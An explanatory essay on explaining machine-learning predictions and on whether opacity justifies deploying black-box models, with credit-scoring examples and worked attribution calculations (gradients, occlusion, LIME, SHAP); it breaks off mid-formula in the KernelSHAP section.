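# Explaining the predictions of trained machine-learning models, and whether opacity excuses deploying them

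## What it means to explain a model's prediction

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning facts about a case into a prediction. A computer derives the rule from records of earlier cases, rather than a programmer writing it. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay, hospitals to estimate who will fall ill, and police forces to forecast where crime will happen. To explain a prediction is to say why the model gave that output for that case. Some organisations that use these models say they are too complicated for anyone to explain their predictions. A common reply is that useful analyses exist, that the organisation has usually not run them, and that opacity would not justify deploying a model anyway. The strength of this reply depends partly on what "explain" means, and people use the word in several ways.

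### From past borrowers to a score

FICO, the company behind the main American consumer credit score, has released anonymised data on homeowners' applications for lines of credit secured on their houses. Researchers often use the data to test explanation methods. According to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), the data cover 10,459 customers who asked for between $5,000 and $150,000. Each customer has 23 features, or model inputs. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) lists them, including the months since the oldest account opened, the percentage of accounts never in arrears, the months since the latest missed payment and the number of recent credit inquiries. Models trained on the data predict whether a customer fell more than 90 days behind at any point within 24 months.

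Write the homeowner's features as x = (x₁, …, x₂₃) and the model as a function f. Before training, f is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. A training algorithm changes those numbers until f(x) comes close, across the past customers, to what those customers went on to do. In logistic regression, an old and simple type of model, there is one number (a weight) for each feature:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₃x₂₃

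A neural network may have millions of adjustable numbers, and no single one of them corresponds to late payments or card balances.

After training, the model gives the new application a score. Suppose the homeowner's score is 0.31, an estimated 31% chance of serious arrears, and the lender refuses everyone above 0.25. Somebody at the lender chose that threshold, which isn't part of the model, so a complete explanation of the refusal has to cover that choice as well as the score.

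The fitted rule also captures only associations in past data. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton describes a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image model trained on it may label everything orange a basketball and still do well on further pictures from the same collection. An explanation could describe that rule perfectly, but the rule would still be bad.

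### Three sources of opacity

A model is a black box to someone who cannot follow its computation because it is too complex or kept secret. In a 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of this opacity: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the model itself. The distinction matters because different forms of opacity need different remedies, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

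Secrecy can make a model opaque whatever its mathematics, and a court order can quickly end this kind of opacity. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) describes the case of Eric Loomis, who was arrested in Wisconsin in 2013 after a drive-by shooting and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. To justify a six-year sentence, the judge cited a score from COMPAS, a program that rates from one to ten how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes. The developer treats the algorithm as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the defence lawyer could examine how it had produced the score. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) notes that Equifax and Wells Fargo also keep their credit models proprietary.

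Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that disclosing source code has little value for people without the training to understand it. A homeowner who cannot read code would need an expert to interpret it, and courts have long experience of calling on experts.

Complexity is a harder problem because even experts can't always understand a complex model. Selbst and Barocas reserve the word "inscrutable" for rules so numerous and entangled that people can't understand them even when all of them are disclosed. They identify four properties that make a model easier to follow: its output changes at a steady rate as an input changes (linearity), always moves in the same direction (monotonicity) and never jumps (continuity), and the model has few inputs (low dimensionality). If a credit model's risk estimate rises with the first missed payment, falls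 with the second and leaps at the third, a reader has no pattern to extrapolate from. Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person can work out what the model would return without running it.

Neural networks usually fail that test. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes them as opaque both in practice and in principle. But the computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), observed that anyone who can run a model can always test what it would predict if the same applicant were a year older or had $1,000 more income. So even when a model is too complex to understand as a whole, it is possible to find out which factors would have changed one person's result. A reader replied under the post that a sufficiently erratic model might give one answer for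 an extra $1,000 and a quite different one for $1,001. That is a fair objection to generalising from a few tests, but each test still shows exactly what the model predicts for that case.

Answering what-if questions requires access to the model, which the homeowner lacks and the lender normally has (unless it rents the model from a vendor on restrictive terms). So when a lender says "nobody can explain this", the reason may be a mathematical limit, or it may be the lender's own contract, staffing or preference.

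### What "why?" can ask

The refused homeowner who asks "why?" could want any of five things, and no single analysis supplies them all.

| Question | What it is about | Analysis that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts about me raised the score, and by how much? | One prediction | Feature attribution |
| What would have had to be different? | One prediction and its near neighbours | Counterfactual explanation |
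| Which past borrowers' records produced this rule? | The training data | Training-data attribution |
| Is the rule sound? | The whole model and how people built it | Tests on new cases, comparison of groups, review of the features and the target |
| Was it right to refuse me? | One decision | A check of the facts, then a judgement under law and policy |

**Which inputs mattered.** Feature attribution gives each feature a numerical share of one prediction. These shares always depend on a baseline, which is a reference case or set of cases. If the baseline is the average applicant, who scores 0.18, the homeowner's score of 0.31 leaves a gap of 0.13 to divide among the features. If it is the average approved applicant, who scores 0.10, the gap is 0.21, and card balances that looked ordinary in the first comparison may take a large share in the second. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive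 Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods, including the popular SHAP family, that all of them rely on assumptions of this sort. They also warn against reading the shares as causal effects. The homeowner cannot tell from a large share for card balances how far the score would drop after paying the cards off, since doing so would also change savings and perhaps other features.

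A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) generated several for the FICO credit data. In one, the applicant would have received a good rating if an external risk estimate had been 72 instead of −9, the code for "no bureau record", so the only thing wrong with the application was a missing file. In another, the applicant would have done better if the last missed payment had been 7 months ago instead of 15. No sensible credit rule rewards a more recent missed payment, so this applicant had grounds for complaint.

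Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish using counterfactual explanations for recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision next time, from using them to contest a decision, which means giving grounds to overturn the one already made. Advice on recourse is useful only if it concerns something the applicant can change, while the strongest grounds for contesting a decision often concern things nobody can change at will, such as race or age. A lender that chooses which counterfactual to send can therefore send a true one that gives the applicant no grounds to contest the decision.

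Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction. It is easy to confuse with explanation by example, which Lipton describes, where a system reports that it classed a tumour as malignant because the tumour resembles certain others. A training example that resembles the new case may have had little influence on the prediction. Measuring a past borrower's influence on a lending model's prediction would require knowing what the model would have predicted if it had been trained without that borrower's record.

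An accurate description of a model's rule does not show whether the rule is sound. Lipton recounts a model for predicting death from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as *less* at risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A correct attribution would have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, but only someone who knew how hospitals work could have seen the danger of using the model to decide who gets treatment. Proxies, which are features or targets that stand in for something else, can cause similar trouble. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, and the cost of care can be a proxy for illness. Proxies are one cause of disparate impact, a markedly worse outcome for one group under a rule that does not mention the group. An analyst finds disparate impact by comparing many people's results, and may miss it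 when looking at the explanation for any one person.

Sometimes a model's rule is clear and statistically well supported but still seems absurd. Felten imagines a credit model that uses the colour of applicants' socks and has good studies to support it. Selbst and Barocas call this property nonintuitiveness and distinguish it from inscrutability, because describing the rules more clearly does not fix it. People then want to know why the rules are what they are, which requires a record of how the developers chose the data, the target and the features. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, makes a related distinction in *What goes into an explanation?* between process-based explanations, which concern how an organisation designs and governs its system, and outcome-based explanations, which concern what happened in a particular decision.

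**Whether the decision was right.** A decision can be wrong even when the rule behind it is sound. A model that is 95% accurate makes a wrong prediction for one applicant in twenty, and this homeowner may be one of them. The inputs may also be false. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses for a high debt-to-income ratio when the ratio on file is out of date. A counterfactual reveals the mistake only if it mentions that ratio and a threshold the applicant already meets. It is much simpler for the bank to show applicants their records and ask them to check for errors.

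*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin et al., 2018) distinguishes "why", the cause of a prediction, from "why-should", its justification. Felten gives the example of a judge whose bad mood may have influenced a sentence but who will cite the law when explaining it. People tend to give cause and justification in one statement, but an analyst can establish the cause of a model's prediction and find no justification for it.

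### Explaining one case or the whole model

Feature attributions and counterfactuals are usually local explanations, which concern a single prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example "Why did my loan get rejected?" and contrasts it with global explanation, an account of the whole system from which one could work out every individual case. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) likewise requires a global explanation to let a person follow the entire reasoning to all the possible outcomes. Most research has pursued local explanations, the easier kind, including 46 of the 50 papers in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020). A local explanation may be enough for the homeowner, but a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats everybody needs more.

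Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. An interpretable model needs no separate method because it is simple enough for a person to see how it reaches each output. Post-hoc methods let an organisation keep whichever model predicts best. But the explanation is then separate from the model, which raises the problem of faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does.

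Avoiding that problem reduced accuracy only slightly on the FICO data. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports an interpretable model made of two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind, a difference of about 200 of the 10,459 customers. The model won first place in a FICO contest in which data scientists saw each model's explanations without its predictions and had to work out what it would predict. One dataset with 23 tidy features cannot show that the loss of accuracy is always so small. Nor does a model's type guarantee that people can follow it. Lipton notes that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Even a single weight can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on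 whether the model also includes old age.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The reply to organisations that plead opacity combines three claims.

1. Useful analyses of a model's predictions exist.
2. Organisations that plead opacity have usually not run them.
3. Opacity does not justify deploying a model.

Whether useful analyses exist is a technical question, and partly a psychological one. Mathematicians can prove what a method must or cannot deliver, experimenters can test it on models whose workings they already know, and researchers can study whether users make better decisions when given the explanation. The answer may well differ for each of the homeowner's five questions.

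The claim about what organisations have done is historical, so the relevant evidence is audits, procurement files, court records and regulators' findings rather than theorems. Supporting the word "usually" requires enough of these records to estimate a proportion. The lack of a published report is only weak evidence that a company did no analysis, since it may have kept the results private.

Whether opacity justifies deploying a model is a question about what an organisation ought to do, so answering it requires argument and any relevant law. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, and Cynthia Rudin, an advocate of interpretable models, are among those who have argued that it does not. That claim could hold even if the other two failed, because without any useful analysis a lender would have even less to show a refused applicant. It also doesn't rule out every opaque model. Chesterman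 points out that regulators rely on clinical trials to approve medicines whose mechanism nobody understands. Ignorance of the mechanism is not part of the justification for approving them.

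## Arguments for and against deploying a model nobody can explain

Kroll and Rudin, both computer scientists, reject opacity as an excuse but disagree about the remedy. Kroll wants organisations to test and document whatever model they use, while Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants them to choose a model that people can understand. The main argument for deploying opaque models comes from medicine, where a less accurate model can mean missed diagnoses.

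### Somebody judged the model fit for use

Kroll's argument has four steps.

1. People build or run software for a purpose, so whoever deploys a system has judged it good enough for that purpose, at least informally.
2. Other people can examine that judgement, even if they can't follow the system's calculations.
3. When a system does resist examination, its designers or operators have chosen to build or use it in that form.
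4. An organisation that deploys an inadequate system is therefore guilty of malpractice and can't blame the technology.

Examining the judgement can mean reading the design records to learn who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. It can also mean measuring the system's inputs, outputs and later effects on people, as an auditor does. A regulator could ask the homeowner's lender why its model predicts 90-day arrears rather than actual losses, and how often the model was wrong about last year's borrowers. The lender could answer both questions without knowing what any weight in the network means.

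Kroll accepts that learned models are often hard to follow and that mathematics limits what anyone can prove about a program, but he calls inscrutability a choice because organisations can design around these limits. Aircraft software is complex too, yet its engineers give firm guarantees about how it behaves. Because computers are deterministic, an organisation that can't reproduce a past decision has engineered its system badly.

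A mistake counts as malpractice only if the operator could have avoided the harm by behaving more responsibly. Kroll adds that hardly anyone has worked out how much care is sufficient. Until somebody does, a lender that tested its model on one month of applications can claim to be as responsible as one that ran a two-year trial.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the deployer's judgement rests on reasons worth examining. A bank may have bought a model because a rival uses it. That would be the bank's fault, but the argument then shows only that deployers ought to have good grounds, not that they do. The argument also changes what "understand" means, since a lender with perfect design records and test results might still have no idea why a particular homeowner scored 0.31.

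Kroll can accept that because he rejects individual explanations as the remedy and wants validation and testing instead. An explanation of one output reveals nothing about how the system treats whole groups. It can also make a bad rule look sensible, because a wrong answer may come with as plausible an explanation as a right one, and people already tend to believe machines. Suppose a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers repay. The correlation may be strong, but good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could dress up. An organisation that examined the model critically would reject it, even if its explanations clearly mentioned clothes. Testing also has to continue after deployment, because the world changes and old data stop describing it. Kroll therefore supports deploying a model only after validation, and he wouldn't support a lender that attached explanations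 to an untested one.

### Choosing a model people can read

Rudin, writing about high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, describes a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the black box. If it imitated the black box perfectly, the organisation could use the explanation instead, so the two must differ somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. An interpretable model doesn't need a second model to explain it, so if it is as accurate as the black box, the organisation has no good reason to prefer the black box.

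A readable model has practical advantages too. A judge who knows something that may not be in the database can see whether the model has already counted it. Simple models also need fewer inputs, which leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

Algorithms can search for small models by minimising the sum

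(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of conditions in the model)

With λ = 0.01, a condition stays in the model only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. One such algorithm produced three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Rudin admits that finding such rules is computationally hard, that many organisations lack the staff to build interpretable models, and that a company would struggle to make money from three rules anyone can copy.

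She suggests two possible regulations. The stronger would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. She accepts that some application may need a black box, but had not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her argument therefore rules out deploying a black box only when an interpretable model is about as accurate.

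### How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, set out the theoretical case on both sides. Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best interpretable model can match the best model overall but cannot beat it. How often the two tie has to be measured, but Rudin expects ties to be common because many different models often predict about equally well on the same data, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one.

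Some of the best recent measurements come from *TabArena*, a running comparison of models on tabular data (rows and columns, like the lender's records). Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) chose its 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 candidates. The strongest standard interpretable model in it is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. A reader can therefore look up what each feature contributed. LightGBM, a popular black box, adds up many decision trees. Each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess, and a 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 ranking, which has 99 entries.

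| Model | Interpretable? | Elo, June 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Average error reduction from switching to the best model on each dataset, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes | 919 | 988 | 34% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,292 | 1,254 | 21% |
| LightGBM | No | 1,532 | 1,411 | 17% |
| Highest-rated model at the time | No | 1,569 | 1,957 | 4% |

The EBM is nearly as accurate as LightGBM. The ratings imply that LightGBM wins on about 71% of datasets, but the averages in the last column suggest that its error is only around 4% lower. Kumo-Tabular, the highest-rated model in October, should beat the EBM on 98% of datasets, with an error around 17% lower. Suppose an EBM is given two borrowers, one of whom will default, and identifies the defaulter 80% of the time. By this rough arithmetic, LightGBM would do so about 81% of the time and Kumo-Tabular about 83%.

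Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many tables that can make predictions from a new one without retraining. Models of this kind have quickly widened the gap between the EBM and the leader, from 277 points in June 2025 to 703 in October 2026. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) implies a rating of 1,998 for a newer leader in November. Rudin's premise still looks reasonable for an EBM against boosted trees, but not against the best models of 2026. Logistic regression, one of the simple methods she named, does much worse than either the EBM or boosted trees.

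These are averages, and the penalty varies a lot between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. Logistic regression came within 0.015 of XGBoost, a black box, on one dataset but scored 0.476 against XGBoost's 0.942 on another. A neural network designed to be interpretable stayed within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises older studies that also found a limited penalty on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks and none in a set of public-policy problems.

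Rudin would object to any test on fixed datasets. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from cable records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. The big improvements came when the team could read a model, notice errors in the records and fix them. A benchmark can't measure that benefit. But a team could use a readable model to clean its data and then deploy a black box trained on the cleaned data, so the example supports building an interpretable model more clearly than deploying one.

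Without testing, an organisation can't easily predict how much worse an interpretable model would perform than a black box. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On classification tasks, such as predicting who will default on a loan, they found no stable ranking and no reliable way to tell in advance which method would do best. A lender that tried one interpretable model and got poor results has therefore not shown that it needs a black box.

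### Medicine and proven accuracy

A few percentage points of accuracy matter a great deal when a model is used to detect cancer. The philosopher Alex London argues from medicine that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs worked. Some treatments with convincing explanations have turned out badly. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

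If medical explanations are this unreliable, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model for its simplicity accepts missed diagnoses for a doubtful benefit. A readable model can also lead to mistakes, such as giving asthma patients less care because the pneumonia model rated them as low-risk. London wants hospitals to use a model only for the exact task they have tested it on, compare it with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking it afterwards.

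One reply is that an accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. A doctor must decide how to use its output, and may ignore a model that gives no reasons or follow it when it is wrong. A less accurate model that doctors understand could do more good. London's trials would detect this if they measured patients' health and not just the model's accuracy.

A more serious weakness in the comparison with drugs is that a model, unlike a pill, may depend on quirks of the place where its developers trained it. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than anything about the patient. A model like that can pass its tests and then fail when a hospital buys new equipment. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem. Explanations can therefore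 help developers find faults that a trial in one hospital would miss, even if patients and doctors get nothing from them.

The case against deploying an opaque model also depends on how much the model does on its own. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

### Judges and experts are opaque too

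People often can't give the real reasons for their decisions, and they invent others afterwards without noticing. If society accepts opaque judges and doctors, it may seem unfair to demand more of a model. Kroll similarly says that people needn't understand every mechanism in a system, just as they don't understand how humans decide.

Babic and Cohen answer with the principle that "ought implies can". Courts can't require judges to report their true motives, because judges may not know them, but developers can build a model whose actual reasons people can see, so it is fair to ask them to. This is a good reply where an interpretable model does the job well enough, but it has less force where only a black box does, because then nobody can see the model's reasons either. Even so, an organisation can rerun a black box with one fact changed, as Felten pointed out, and nobody can do that with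 a judge.

Some people defend opaque models by comparing them to specialists, whose advice patients follow without understanding it. But a family doctor who consults a specialist can ask whether a particular symptom affected the diagnosis, and a careless specialist may be sued or lose their licence. Rudin notes that companies selling risk scores often lose nothing when a score is wrong, even though a prisoner may serve extra years because of the error. The comparison therefore supports relying on a model only if it has a proven record and someone is held responsible for its mistakes.

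### Attaching an explanation to a black box

Babic and Cohen call the explanations an organisation might add to its black box "fool's gold". In their account, the software fits a simple model to the black box's outputs, then presents the simple model's reasons as the black box's own. Several simple models may fit equally well and give different reasons. In their example of a defendant hoping for parole, the software could just as easily pick out a missing high-school qualification or the colour of a T-shirt. Anyone would dismiss the T-shirt, but the qualification sounds sensible, so the defendant might spend a year earning it with no assurance that it would help.

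Babic and Cohen discuss the view of the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who thinks a rejected loan applicant doesn't need to know the true cause of the decision. In her view, the bank has to justify its refusal, so it may cite any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, whether or not income drove the model's output. Babic and Cohen respond with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never applies that test to white defendants. Each stated reason is acceptable on its own, and only the pattern across cases reveals the discrimination. A lender that picked from a list of acceptable reasons could hide discrimination in the same way, perhaps without knowing it.

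Their criticism applies to explanations that substitute one model for another, but not to counterfactual explanations that come from rerunning the black box itself. Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too broad for the same reason, since an account can be incomplete and still true. She separately objects that counterfactual explanations don't help a decision-maker weigh information from outside the database.

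*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, defends even explanations that only approximate the model. It argues that they can improve doctors' working understanding of a system, increase the combined accuracy of doctor and model, and help doctors justify their decisions. These claims are about how doctors behave, so supporting them requires experiments with doctors.

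### When deployment is justified

None of these arguments supports deploying a model with an explanation in place of testing. Kroll and London would both require validation before deployment. Babic and Cohen add a presumption in favour of interpretable models, which an organisation could overcome with evidence that a black box suited the task better. They do not propose a general ban on black boxes because it might reduce accuracy and hold back new technology.

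A lender could meet all these conditions by training both kinds of model on the same records and testing them on later borrowers. The lender would have no good reason to use the black box unless it did better, and would then have to weigh the gain against what applicants lose. Babic and Cohen illustrate the loss with an imaginary law school that admits anyone whose entrance-test score divided by 100, plus grade average divided by 2, exceeds 3.5. An applicant with a test score of 175 and a grade average of 3.8 gets 3.65 and can check the result by hand, which nobody can do with Kumo-Tabular.

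Validation is also harder for a lender than for many hospitals. A hospital can follow up the patients its model classifies as healthy, but a lender doesn't see whether the people it refuses would have repaid. It could estimate how many would by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects. Without some such evidence, the lender can't show that the model is right about the people it turns away, and London's own standard counts against deploying it.

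The hardest case is a black box that has passed its tests and is clearly more accurate than any model people can understand. In criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, Babic and Cohen would sometimes give up accuracy, perhaps a lot of it, so that people could see the reasons for a decision and appeal it. London would first want evidence that the benefit to patients outweighs the additional errors.

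## How feature attribution scores are computed

Some feature attribution methods fit a simple model to the black box, the practice Babic and Cohen criticised. Others run the black box itself on altered inputs. These differ in which altered inputs they use and how they turn the results into one number per feature.

A made-up credit model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Let a be the number of months an applicant is behind on payments, and b the share of the credit limit in use, from 0 to 1. The model's risk score, in points, is

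f(a,b) = 2a + b + 3a²b

The applicant is one month behind and has used the whole limit, so a = 1, b = 1 and the score is 6. The baseline is a person with no arrears and no balance, (0,0), who scores 0. Someone one month behind with an empty card scores 2, and someone up to date with a full card scores 1. Five methods give these scores for the same prediction:

| Method | Score for a | Score for b | Total | What a score measures |
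|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8 | 4 | 12 | How fast the output rises as the feature increases from its present value |
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 | 9 | How far the output falls if this feature alone returns to the baseline |
| LIME, at one setting | 4 | 3 | 7 | The feature's weight in a linear model fitted to nearby cases |
| SHAP | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | The average change from adding the feature, over every order of adding them |
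| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 2 | 6 | The change due to the feature as all features move steadily from the baseline to the applicant |

All five rows are correct. They differ because the last term, 3a²b, depends on both features, and nothing in the model determines how to divide it between them.

### Gradients and occlusion

The gradient is the list of the model's partial derivatives, one for each feature:

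∂f/∂a = 2 + 6ab = 8 and ∂f/∂b = 1 + 3a² = 4

Another day in arrears is about 1/30 of a month, so it should add roughly 8/30, or 0.27, points to this applicant's score, and running the model confirms this. Gradients take little compute for neural networks because the software that trains a network already computes derivatives. They describe small changes from the applicant's current values, so they don't have to add up to 6. They also depend on units. If the lender recorded arrears in days, the gradient for a would be 0.27, and card use would look 15 times as important as arrears instead of half as important.

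A gradient can also be zero for a feature that is entirely responsible for the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only input. A credit model might behave like this if its risk estimate stopped rising after the fifth missed payment. If it refused an applicant with ten missed payments, the gradient would correctly show that an eleventh would make no difference, but it would not help explain the refusal.

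Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records the fall in the output:

- for a: f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 6 − 1 = 5
- for b: f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 6 − 2 = 4

These are two of the what-if tests that Felten described. The homeowner's lender could run one for each of its 23 features in well under a second. The total is 9 because removing either feature also removes the 3 points from the joint term, so occlusion counts those points twice.

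Removing features one at a time can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a recent bankruptcy or a court judgment, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone leaves the decision unchanged, so both get a score of zero. Those scores are accurate for single changes, but anyone who reads them as shares of the blame will conclude that neither fact mattered.

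### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the kind of method Babic and Cohen had in mind. LIME works in four steps.

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in an email or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by switching off random parts, and run the black box on each copy.
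3. Give each copy z a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the analyst chooses.
4. Find the linear model g that minimises the sum of weight × (f(z) − g(z))², using no more than a fixed number of parts.

The weights in g are the scores. Fitting them doesn't require any knowledge of how the black box works inside.

In the credit example, switching a feature off means setting it to 0, so there are only four copies (including the original), with outputs 6, 2, 1 and 0. A width of about 1.2 halves a copy's weight for each feature switched off. The best-fitting linear model then gives a score of 4 for a and 3 for b. The score for a is a weighted average of the two effects that arrears can have, 5 points with a full card and 2 with an empty one. The full-card case is closer to the applicant, so it counts double, which gives (5 + 5 + 2)/3 = 4.

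The scores depend on the width σ. As σ shrinks, they approach the occlusion scores, (5,4). As it grows, they approach (3.5,2.5), which are also the SHAP scores, though with more than two features this limit generally differs from the SHAP scores. An analyst who sampled tiny changes in a and b around (1,1) would get scores close to the gradient. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the weighting by judgement, and there is no theorem for choosing the right width.

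The linear model is also wrong about some of the cases it was meant to describe. Here it predicts 5.67 for the applicant instead of 6, and −1.33 for the baseline instead of 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a black box is strongly curved even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They propose measuring the error on the sampled copies and showing it to the user, so a lender using LIME could at least report how badly the explanation fitted.

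An approximate explanation can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out test posts. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", but LIME did. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for one from a large image network.

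### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is the rise in profit when they arrive, averaged over every order in which the employees could arrive one at a time.

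For a prediction, the features are the players. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and the rest have their baseline values. The credit example has two orders:

- arrears first: a adds 2, then b adds 4
- card use first: b adds 1, then a adds 5

The averages are (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 for a and (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 for b. With d features, the formula for feature i is

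φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output with every feature present minus the output with none.
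- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
- Linearity: if v is a sum of two payoffs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

The credit example shows why no other rule satisfies the axioms. Of its 6 points, 2 need only a, 1 needs only b, and 3 need both. By the dummy axiom and efficiency, the first 2 points go to a and the next 1 to b. By symmetry and efficiency, a and b split the last 3 equally. By linearity, these shares add up to 3.5 for a and 2.5 for b. The general proof, as Sarpong and Commey outline it, breaks any payoff into pieces of this kind.

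Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They justified it with a different set of axioms: local accuracy (the scores add up to the prediction), missingness (absent features score zero) and consistency (if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, its score can't fall). They claimed that these made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample that adds the features in one fixed order instead of averaging over orders. With arrears always first, the credit example gives (2,4), which meets all three conditions. The error doesn't affect the scores that SHAP software produces, but the counterexample shows that averaging matters, because without it a lender could shift part of the score from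 one feature to another by choosing the order.

Lundberg and Lee tested whether attribution methods match people's judgments of fair credit. They asked people to assign credit for an imaginary sickness score, which was 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, occlusion gives each one −3, because removing either raises the score from 2 to 5. SHAP gives each +1, so that the two add up to the patient's score of 2. In this test and a similar one about sharing prize money, people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with rival methods. This is some evidence that the axioms capture ordinary ideas of fair credit, though both puzzles were tiny and the samples were 30 and 52 people.

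### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula needs the model's output for every set of features. Two features have 4 sets, but the homeowner's 23 have 2²³, or 8,388,608. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sets, a number with 3,011 digits. Chen and colleagues note that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast exact method that works for every model.

One way to avoid this is to sample random orders and average the results. A thousand orders of the homeowner's features take about 24,000 runs of the model, and the estimate improves with more orders.

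KernelSHAP usually needs fewer runs. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's linear fit returns exact Shapley values if each set S has the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d,|S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

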